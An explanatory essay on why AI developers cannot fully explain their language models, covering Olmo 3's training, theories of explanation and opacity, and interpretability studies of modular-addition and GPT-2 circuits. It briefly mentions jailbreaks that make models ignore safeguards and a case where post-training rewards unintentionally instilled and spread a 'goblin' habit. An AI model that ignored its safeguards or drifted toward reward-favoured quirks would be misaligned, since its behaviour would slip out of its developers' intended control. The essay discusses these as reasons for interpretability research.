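# Why the makers of AI systems cannot fully explain them, and the case for studying existing systems before building new ones

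## What developers know about their systems and what they do not

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce a likely continuation of it. A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of stored numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers using enormous amounts of text. As a result, the companies that make these models can read every number inside them but generally cannot say why a model gives a particular answer. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. It lags well behind the development of the models, and some people argue that developers should slow down and study the systems they have before building stronger ones.

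### Making a language model

Most companies keep their training methods secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the institute released all the code, training data, finished networks, and copies saved during training. The larger version has 32 billion weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. It is small compared with frontier models (the most capable at a given time), but its basic training method is the common one.

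People made many decisions in that recipe. They chose the architecture, meaning which operations happen in which order and how many times, and the training objective, which was to predict the next piece of text. They also built the data pipeline, though they controlled the data less directly. The pipeline started with 252.6 billion web documents. Automatic filters deleted boilerplate such as "items in cart" and removed pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.7 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. Reading those at one per second would take about 300 years, so the team chose rules for selecting text and never saw most of the text itself. For example, within each topic they dropped the worst 40% by an automatic quality score and repeated the best material up to seven times.

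The full training run, which produced a model that reasons step by step, took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million.

### One token through the network

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Each number is just a position in a list of known fragments.

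If the word "bat" is a single token, the network first looks up a vector for it, which in the larger Olmo 3 is a row of 5,120 numbers. Training has set these numbers too, and they roughly encode what the token might mean. The vector then passes through 64 layers in turn, each a block of arithmetic with two parts.

The first part, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the vector for "bat" may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appeared earlier in the text, attention can remove the traces of the animal.

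The second part is the feed-forward part, and it contains the neurons. A neuron is a single unit that takes in the whole vector and produces one number, its activation. In simplified form:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

The x's are the numbers in the token's vector, the w's are the neuron's weights, and f is a fixed function that roughly pushes negative totals towards zero. (Olmo 3 multiplies two such sums together, but the difference matters little here.) The layer multiplies each activation by another set of weights, adds the results to the vector and passes it on. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

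A model's weights stay the same for every user and question, but its activations exist only while it processes a particular input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the width of the feed-forward part. The 32-billion-weight model of the previous Olmo generation, which also has 64 layers, has 64 × 27,648, or about 1.77 million, neurons. A thousand-token conversation with it therefore generates nearly 1.8 billion neuron activations. The same calculation gives about 3.4 million neurons for the 70-billion-weight model in *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss project.

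Where do the weights come from? Researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts it, so they start with random ones. The untrained network produces gibberish. Training then shows it real text and measures its loss, the error in its predictions:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

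The loss is close to zero when the model makes a confident correct guess and large when it makes a confident wrong one. For every weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In its first and longest training stage, the larger Olmo 3 processed 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8.4 million. That works out to roughly 650,000 rounds of adjustments, each changing billions of weights. No person reviews any of these changes, and it's hard to see what reviewing one would involve.

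A model fresh from this process does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good replies, then on human judgements of which replies are better, and then often on problems with checkable answers, where a correct solution earns a reward. Post-training uses comparatively little text. By the figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), it used 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the 5.93 trillion in the smaller model's main run. Post-training is also the part of training with the least theory behind it. Ettinger and colleagues had to run its stages several times with different settings, at one point trying four learning rates (how much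 each step changes the model) in parallel, because they could not predict which would work best.

### What the developers can and cannot tell

Developers know their system's code exactly because they wrote it, and they store the data themselves. They can inspect any weight, and any activation for any input. Given enough time, a person could redo the arithmetic behind an answer by hand and get the same answer.

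First, developers do not know which computation produced a given answer. When a model multiplies two numbers correctly, it may have memorised the result, worked through the digits, or used a shortcut that no textbook contains. The recorded activations are enough to determine the method in principle, but no one can simply read it off them.

Developers also can't work out from the numbers what a model will do with a new kind of input. They generally have to run the model and see, and nobody can run every input. This makes it hard to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that the only way to discover a jailbreak is to stumble on one by trying.

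Developers often don't know why training gave the result it did. In one well-documented case, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company noticed but wasn't alarmed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and that staff found that users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality got 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. During post-training, OpenAI had rewarded replies that suited this personality, without intending to encourage talk of goblins. But in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, the reward scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same problem without them.

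The habit of mentioning goblins then appeared in answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's replies mentioning goblins went into later training data, which reinforced the habit. This is an inference, based on the fact that mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the setting, and that the later data contained many of them. OpenAI was already training its next model when it found the cause, and that model had the same habit.

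OpenAI had all the relevant evidence, and finding the cause still took months. The published investigation found it by comparing outputs, rewards and training data, not by reading an explanation out of the weights. This case was easy in one respect, because mentions of goblins are easy to count. A bad habit not tied to a particular word would be much harder to spot.

### Two meanings of "black box"

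People often sum this up by calling AI models black boxes. The phrase combines two claims, that we cannot look inside the models and that we have not understood what we see there. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) separates them. James Henry, a self-described armchair researcher, attended a university event where a speaker asked which group of people fully understands modern AI, with options ranging from mathematicians to named AI pioneers. The answer on the slide was that AIs are black boxes and no one does. Henry agrees that no one fully understands them, but objects to the claim that we cannot look inside.

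Only people without a model's weights are unable to look inside it. A customer who uses Claude or ChatGPT over the internet sends text and gets text back, but Anthropic's own staff can inspect Claude's weights, and for some models anyone can. The *Kimi K3* model card says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released all 2.8 trillion of the model's weights, so anyone with sufficient hardware can inspect them. Outsiders usually still have less to work with than the developer, because most such releases leave out the training data. Without it, it is much harder to work out why a model turned out as it did. Olmo 3 is one of the few releases that include it.

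Nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how AI systems work, but researchers disagree about how much remains unexplained. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now thinks most neurons are readable, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees.

Henry thinks this is normal for a young science. He compares AI systems to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, yet nobody calls the worm a black box. The comparison is good but not especially comforting, because even a modest language model has over a million neurons. However, artificial networks are far easier to experiment on. A researcher can record every unit at once and switch any of them off, which no biologist can do nearly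 as cleanly in a living animal.

### Written programs and grown ones

Conventional software doesn't have this problem, at least not in this form. In one of Amodei's examples, a video game character speaks a line of dialogue because a programmer put it there.

People do not completely understand ordinary software either. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, contains tens of millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors. No one person knows all of it, and its behavior regularly surprises experts. But conventional programs include a record of purpose. An engineer can usually trace a fault to particular lines, which have an author, a date, and sometimes a comment explaining what they were for. Programmers also divided the program into parts and gave each part a job. A neural network's weights have no such record. Each weight has its value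 because that value lowered the loss, and training does not require the network to keep separate jobs in separate places.

For this reason, researchers often say that models are grown. Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the line that they are "grown more than they are built", and compares the process to raising a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions and the exact structure emerges. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard made the same point to Quanta Magazine using a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

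The comparison to gardening is fair about where a model's structure comes from, but it understates how much developers can see. They can read every value inside a model, and they can save a copy partway through training and start again from there. A gardener can't do either with a tomato plant. Amodei calls the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which seems too strong, because doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. Language models are stranger in that developers can measure them perfectly and still not understand them.

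### What the laboratories admit

Developers themselves say that they do not fully understand their systems. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work", Amodei wrote in 2025. His essay argues for more interpretability research, from which he says Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage. But OpenAI, a competitor, describes the situation in much the same way. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company designs the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge", and calls the result a web of connections that no human can easily decipher. The accompanying technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), says in its opening sentence that "we still understand very little" about neural networks, despite their rapid gains in capability.

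More statements followed in September 2026, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected several in *Behind the Curtain*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming so capable. His remark is about AI's effects on the world, and it would hold even if engineers could explain every weight. Evan Hubinger's concern is more directly about the models. He leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests whether models stick to the goals their developers intended, and he wrote that this kind of auditing "is starting to get really hard". To keep up, he expects to need new techniques, including ones that look inside the model.

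## What it means to understand an AI system

When Amodei writes that developers do not understand their own creations, he could mean that they cannot predict what a model will do, cannot control it, or cannot explain it. These failures don't always go together. Understanding also comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who explains the Earth's orbit by saying that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around. The explanation is correct and good enough for a classroom, but not for an astrophysics seminar. Asking whether anyone understands a model is therefore not much use until we specify the behaviour and the standard.

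### Predicting, controlling and explaining

A person can predict a model's behaviour over some range of inputs if they can say what it will do before anyone runs the model or a copy of it. This definition excludes running a copy because anyone with the weights could do that with the same settings and forecast the original almost perfectly, without learning anything about why it behaves as it does.

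A person can control a model if they can reliably get the behaviour they want, over some range of inputs, by changing the prompt, the training or the weights. They can explain a behaviour if they can say what factors it depends on and how it would change if those factors were different.

People often have one of these without the others. Harbour towns had usable tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides. Geologists can explain why Japan has so many earthquakes, but can't predict when the next large one will come. Post-training gives developers a lot of control with little explanation. They can make a model more polite by rewarding polite replies, without knowing which of the billions of small changes to the model made it so. They may also get something they didn't ask for, as OpenAI found with the goblins.

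Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks this imbalance is typical of the whole field. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) separates scientific understanding from "operational rigor", the testing and monitoring that keep a system reliable. Aircraft engineers test their designs too, but they test them against a theory of flight that already predicts roughly what will happen. Nguyen argues that AI developers use testing in place of such a theory. The field does have some impressive predictions, notably scaling laws, fitted formulas that forecast a model's loss (its average prediction error) from its size and the amount of training data. But these formulas wouldn't have predicted the goblins.

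### What counts as an explanation

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation suits neural networks well because he builds it around experiments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is an experimental change that affects E only through C. Explaining an event then means saying what would have happened if things had been different.

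Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use the example of a plant whose height depends on how much water and fertiliser it gets:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

The a's are fixed numbers that give the effect of each extra unit, and U covers unknown sources of error. If the equation correctly gives how much taller the plant would have been with another litre of water, it explains the plant's height in a modest way, even though it is not a law of nature. The equation leaves out the colour of the pot because changing the colour would not affect the height.

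The equation also has limits. Giving the plant a whole season's water on the last day will not make it grow tall. Watering it with a high-pressure hose will damage it, so the pressure will affect its height separately from the amount of water. People who experiment on neural networks have the same problem. If they force a neuron to a value it never normally takes, the output may change because the whole computation has broken down, not because the neuron did the job they suspected.

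For Hitchcock and Woodward, one explanation is deeper than another if it stays correct under a wider range of changes to the system. A theory of how plants grow would be deeper than the equation, because it would still hold in a drought or a flood. Deeper explanations can be less accurate, though. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that in biology and the social sciences, rough rules drawn straight from data are often more accurate than deeper theories under the conditions the data came from. The same could easily happen with language models. A simple statistical rule might predict a model's refusals on ordinary prompts better than any account of its internal workings, but fail on unusual prompts.

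Suppose a model correctly answers that 17 × 24 is 408. It could have memorised the answer or worked through the digits, and knowing why it said 408 means knowing what it would have said if the numbers or its own workings were different. A model that had memorised common products would probably fail on a pair of ten-digit numbers that nobody has ever written down. A model that worked through the digits would have a better chance, and disabling the part that handles carrying would cause a particular kind of error.

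Woodward's account doesn't address whether people can use the answers. Henk de Regt (2015), another philosopher of science, treats understanding as a skill rather than a stock of knowledge. For him, understanding something means being able to use a theory to predict its behaviour, which requires the theory to be intelligible. One of his criteria for intelligibility is that scientists can see a theory's characteristic consequences without calculating exactly. For example, anyone who knows that a gas consists of flying molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder.

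Knowing a language model's weights does not give anyone this kind of understanding, because the only general way to work out their consequences is to do the arithmetic. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that takes roughly 64 billion operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight.

De Regt allows that an intelligible theory can provide understanding even if it is idealised or fictional. Such a theory is fine for a gas, because physicists know fairly well what they have left out, but it is riskier for a chatbot. "The model wants to please you" is easy to use and gives some correct predictions, but researchers can't use it to work out which part of the network to change or what would happen if they did. An explanation of a model needs to be usable, and its predictions need to stay correct when researchers change the network.

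### The task, the algorithm and the parts

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that we have to understand any machine that processes information at three levels. He used a cash register as an example.

At the level of the task, the register adds. Marr also wanted to know why addition is the right task. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, the order of the items shouldn't affect the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets all three requirements, but multiplication doesn't. At the level of the algorithm, the register might add the rightmost digits first and carry any extra digit to the next column, or convert the prices to binary and add those. At the level of the physical parts, it might use toothed wheels or transistors, though a child could follow the same algorithm with a pencil.

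Someone who understands a system at one level doesn't automatically understand it at the others. A person could list every transistor in the register and still not notice that it adds. Two researchers had much the same problem when they tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a real microprocessor.

Developers know how a language model runs physically, down to each multiplication on each chip. They also know the task they trained it on, which is predicting the next token. They are much less sure what task it is carrying out in a given reply, since predicting the next token can involve reciting a poem, doing arithmetic, or imitating someone who is bad at arithmetic. They mostly don't know what algorithm the model uses to carry out the task. The weights determine every step of the computation, but reading them is closer to reading an inventory of transistors than to reading an algorithm.

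With a cash register, it is clear which level a question belongs to. Nguyen argues that this is not clear in deep learning (the building and training of many-layered networks). Researchers often can't tell whether to attribute a behaviour to single neurons, to the way layers interact, to the training procedure or to the data. For example, an engineer who looked for the cause of the goblin habit in the finished network might have found neurons that respond to goblins, but the habit came from the rewards.

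### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers encountered a version of this problem in computer simulations before it arose with language models. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the elements that matter for knowing how the result came about and whether to trust it. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know all of these elements.

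Opacity in this sense is always relative to someone. Claude is more opaque to a customer than to Anthropic's staff. If every weight is a relevant element, Claude is essentially opaque to the staff too, because no human can learn billions of numbers. That ignorance would be fairly uninteresting, like not knowing everything in a large warehouse.

Humphreys says that what counts as a relevant element depends on the process, and an example he borrows from the physicist Steven Weinberg suggests a better reading. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, with no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it, even for someone who had memorised it. If the relevant elements of a language model are like temperature, patterns made of many activations at once, then its developers lack a list of those elements, whether or not there are too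 many to learn. This reading is also more hopeful, because the list might be short enough for people to use.

Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person could have about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. Each can exist without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody would find that out by reading the code.

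A language model scores very unevenly on these:

- **Functional transparency.** Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the system learns. Developers know the learning algorithm but mostly lack the learned one, which produces the answers.
- **Structural transparency.** Developers have this only in a thin sense. They can read the code and follow any number through the layers. But a map of a program's components helps when each component has a recognisable job, and it helps much less when the components are huge numbers of tiny, similar units. Someone could trace every neuron's response and still not know how much each one contributed to the result, or why.
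- **Run transparency.** Developers do best here. They can record the input, the activations and the random choices behind any reply. They can keep records of the training run too.

OpenAI solved the goblin case with run transparency, finding the cause in its records without learning what algorithm its model follows. This supports Creel's view that one form of transparency can be enough for a particular job. It also suggests a limit, since records of past runs don't help with a behaviour that the model has not shown yet.

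In earlier work, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if we slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel objects that for a long program this could take more than a lifetime. At one operation per second, the larger Olmo 3 would take about 2,000 years to produce a single token. Her second objection is more serious because it would apply even with unlimited time. A person who had checked every step still might not see how the steps work together to produce the answer.

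### Learning from a model is a different question

Some philosophers think that people overstate the problem of opacity. Emily Sullivan makes the best-known argument for this view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). One of her main cases is Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of over 700,000 patients. In tests on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases, its forecasts were better than those of rival methods. One of the researchers admitted that the team could build such models without knowing how the models work. Does this stop doctors from using Deep Patient to learn about disease?

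Sullivan argues that opacity limits us less than "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She compares Deep Patient with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who moved two kinds of coin around a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board separates into clusters, even though no coin requires a majority of its own kind. Anyone can understand this model completely, but it could not explain why real cities are segregated until someone collected evidence on whether such preferences drive people's moves.

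Sullivan's argument is convincing for the checkerboard but less so for Deep Patient, because checking the link may require some idea of what the network relies on. She mentions an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She accepts that modellers need this kind of high-level knowledge, but denies that they need the fine detail.

In any case, Sullivan's question is about understanding diseases and cities, which she separates from our question of understanding the model itself. She grants that ignorance of a model's inner workings can prevent people from understanding how it works. Someone could accept her whole argument and still think that Anthropic does not understand Claude.

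Her idea does apply to explanations of neural networks, however. Any such explanation is itself a simplified model of the network, so it needs evidence that it matches what the network actually computes. Interpretability researchers call this match faithfulness. Without that evidence, a neat explanation of how a language model multiplies is in the same position as Schelling's checkerboard before anyone had studied real neighbourhoods.

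### A table, a worm and a drug

Someone with a table of a model's replies to every possible prompt could predict the model perfectly. They could even answer some of Woodward's questions, by looking up what the model would have replied if the prompt had been different. No one could build this table in practice, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the ten-token prompts alone would fill 10⁵⁰ rows, which is about the number of atoms in the Earth.

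Most people would still say that the owner doesn't understand the model. The owner can't use the table to answer questions about the model's internals, such as what would happen if someone disabled a neuron. They also lack the skill de Regt describes, because they can't predict any row without looking it up. Wei describes a view on which understanding involves compression, which means having a short description from which one can recover the rest. For example, someone who knows the rule for factorials (multiply all the whole numbers from 1 up to n) can work out every entry in a table of them.

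In Wei's own logic of understanding, an explanation similarly ranks lower if it joins alternatives with "or". For example, "lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line" covers more forest fires than "lightning", but is less informative about any one of them. The giant table is an explanation of this kind, with alternatives covering every prompt.

The weights are already a compression of the table. The larger Olmo 3 replaces all the table's rows with 32 billion numbers, but reading those numbers doesn't help anyone understand the model. A useful explanation therefore has to be much shorter than the weights, and some researchers argue that no such explanation exists for a large network.

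Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, yet they still argue about its behaviour, partly because they lack information. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next, nor the effects of chemicals that drift between neurons that are not directly connected. A language model's weights include the connection strengths, and the model has no such chemicals. Its developers have the complete data that worm biologists lack and still cannot fully explain the model, so missing data can't be the whole problem.

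Biologists killed individual neurons with a laser to work out which ones make the worm back away from a touch on the head. They understand that reflex quite well, although they understand the worm as a whole rather poorly. This is mildly encouraging, because it shows that people can understand a good deal about particular things a system does even when no one fully understands the system.

Doctors have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, but researchers still debate how it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing its mechanism. On Woodward's account, the trial still provides a shallow explanation: some patients improved because they took the drug, and would not have improved otherwise.

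Philosophers who equate explanation with describing a mechanism want more. Carl Craver holds that even the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse is only a sketch, because it leaves out how channels in the cell membrane open and close. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The critics are surely partly right about neural networks, since an explanation that listed every weight would be useless. An explanation needs only the details that change the answer to a what-if question.

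Good trials are a sensible basis for using a drug that is not fully understood, such as lithium, and good tests are a sensible basis for using an AI model. People sometimes use this comparison to argue that society can live with unexplained AI. But a trial is evidence only about patients like those in the trial, at the doses they took. Lithium becomes toxic not far above the useful dose, so doctors monitor its level in the blood. Tests of a model are limited in the same way, because chatbot users send prompts unlike anything in the tests, and some are looking for failures. Unlike lithium, which stays the same, models are replaced every few months, and developers have to start testing again.

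### Four tests for a claimed explanation

Suppose a researcher claims that a model multiplies two-digit numbers by the method children learn at school, working through the digits and carrying. The claim sounds plausible, but that is very little evidence that it is true. The standards above suggest four ways to test it. Researchers have an explanation that comes close to passing all four tests for one tiny network, which adds numbers the way a clock adds hours.

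- **It predicts new cases.** The researcher should say in advance how the model will do on problems that played no part in working out the explanation. If the model really carries digits, for example, its mistakes should be concentrated in problems with a lot of carrying.
- **It gives the result of an intervention.** If the researcher disables whatever does the carrying and nothing else, the model should answer that 17 × 24 is 288, which is what the school method gives with every carry left out. A vague drop in accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because damage almost anywhere in the network could cause one.
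- **It is shorter than the system.** A person should be able to use the explanation without redoing the model's arithmetic. The giant table fails here, and so does a printout of the weights.
- **It covers a stated range of inputs.** "Two-digit numbers written as numerals" is a range, and the explanation may well fail for numbers written as words. It should also hold throughout the range. Hitchcock and Woodward compare a formula that is right only at scattered points to a stopped watch, which shows the correct time twice a day.

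## A small network explained completely

Researchers have come closest to completely explaining a trained network with one that does a single kind of sum. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on modular addition, in which counting starts again from 0 on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks work in a similar way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network's modulus was 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

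The network was a transformer, the same general design as a chatbot, but it had only one layer, compared with 64 in the larger Olmo 3. It had 512 neurons, and its published dimensions imply about 226,000 weights. Only 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions are possible, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It memorised those, and much later in training it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too, a late jump called "grokking". It must therefore have learned some general method, and Nanda and colleagues set out to find it.

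### Addition by rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go once round the circle in order. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before.

1. The network looks up a point on the circle for each input. For the number a, the point's coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa).
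2. Attention and the neurons combine the two points into the point for the sum, using identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The last weights give every candidate answer c a score:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because going past a full turn has the same effect.

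This is easy to check by hand with a modulus of 7. Take a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. Then 3 has the coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 has (−0.223, −0.975). Step 2 gives:

cos(w × 8) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(w × 8) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

The point (0.62, 0.78) is 51.4 degrees round the circle, which is the position of 1. The table lists the scores for all seven candidates on this circle and on a second circle with k = 2.

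| Candidate c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The right answer, 1, scores highest on either circle alone, but using both raises its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency leaves almost no lead. At frequency 14, for example, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

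The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the answer off by 8 would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer. Larger moduli don't need many more frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the right answer a reasonable lead over the others.

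### How they checked

The table in which the network looks up its inputs contains 113 × 128 = 14,464 numbers with no obvious pattern. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had noticeable strength, and the rest of the network relied on five of them.

Such a pattern could still be a by-product of some other method. To test this, the researchers fitted a simple formula, built from the sines and cosines of one frequency, to the activations of each of 433 neurons, then replaced the activations with the formulas' values. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%.

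They also removed the five frequencies from the output scores, and performance fell to chance. When they instead removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had apparently been noise. Finally, they erased the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five cosines and five sines. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

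This result does unusually well on the four tests for an explanation. The formula is short, covers every possible question, and gives the results of interventions. It isn't quite complete, because the five cosines account for only 95% of the variation in the output scores and the other 79 neurons fit the pattern less well.

### What made it possible

The researchers chose the task, so they already knew what the network was computing and only had to find out how. They could also run the network on all 12,769 possible inputs.

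In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) argues that the researchers could decode the network only because they could recognise Fourier structure. Park is making a case for public funding of mathematics and so has a reason to stress this, but the point seems right. Someone who didn't know about Fourier transforms would have had 14,464 meaningless numbers and no obvious next step.

Even networks trained on similar tasks are harder to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) looks at other operations in modular arithmetic and notes that some have no known algorithm of this kind to compare a network with. Nobody has a candidate formula for most of what a language model does, such as judging whether a joke is funny.

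### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found versions of this method in networks with different depths, moduli and random starting weights, which made it look like the natural solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found networks that solve the same task differently. They call the first method the Clock. When they fixed the attention to weight all tokens equally, the network learned a method they call the Pizza.

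A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 and the midpoint between 2 and 4 both lie on the line from the centre to 3. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so the line through 3 and 9 can represent the answer 6.

This method has a weakness. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the two sums are different. The scores reflect this:

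Pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one scores highest, but it shrinks the margin when a and b are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one such network and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. Combining several circles compensates for the small margins. The network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

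A Clock network and a Pizza network can both have perfect accuracy, so ordinary tests of their answers would not distinguish them. Many networks seem to use neither method. Zhong and colleagues found that only about 34% of the one-layer networks they trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. The researchers left the others largely unexplained.

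McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In both, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. Whether the networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. The detail still matters for prediction, because someone who mistook a Pizza network for a Clock would not expect it to have trouble with opposite numbers.

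### One sentence pattern in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried the same kind of analysis on a real language model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has about 124 million weights in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from particular earlier tokens. The paper studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object.

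The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads that works roughly as a person might. It finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat. Others use this to turn the attention of later heads away from "John", and these copy the remaining name to the output. To trace the paths between heads, the researchers replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's score for "Mary" fell relative to its score for "John".

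When they replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit kept 87% of this preference. The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, an extra sentence about Mary should cause more errors. Adding one raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

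The 87% makes the explanation sound more complete than it is:

- Wang and colleagues did not study what the neurons contribute. But when they disabled the feed-forward part of every layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.
- Disabling the three main heads that copy the name cost only 5% of the preference, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backups matched the full model's performance even more closely than the 26 heads did, although it left out parts that the model can use.
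- In a deliberate search, the team found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87% of the original preference.
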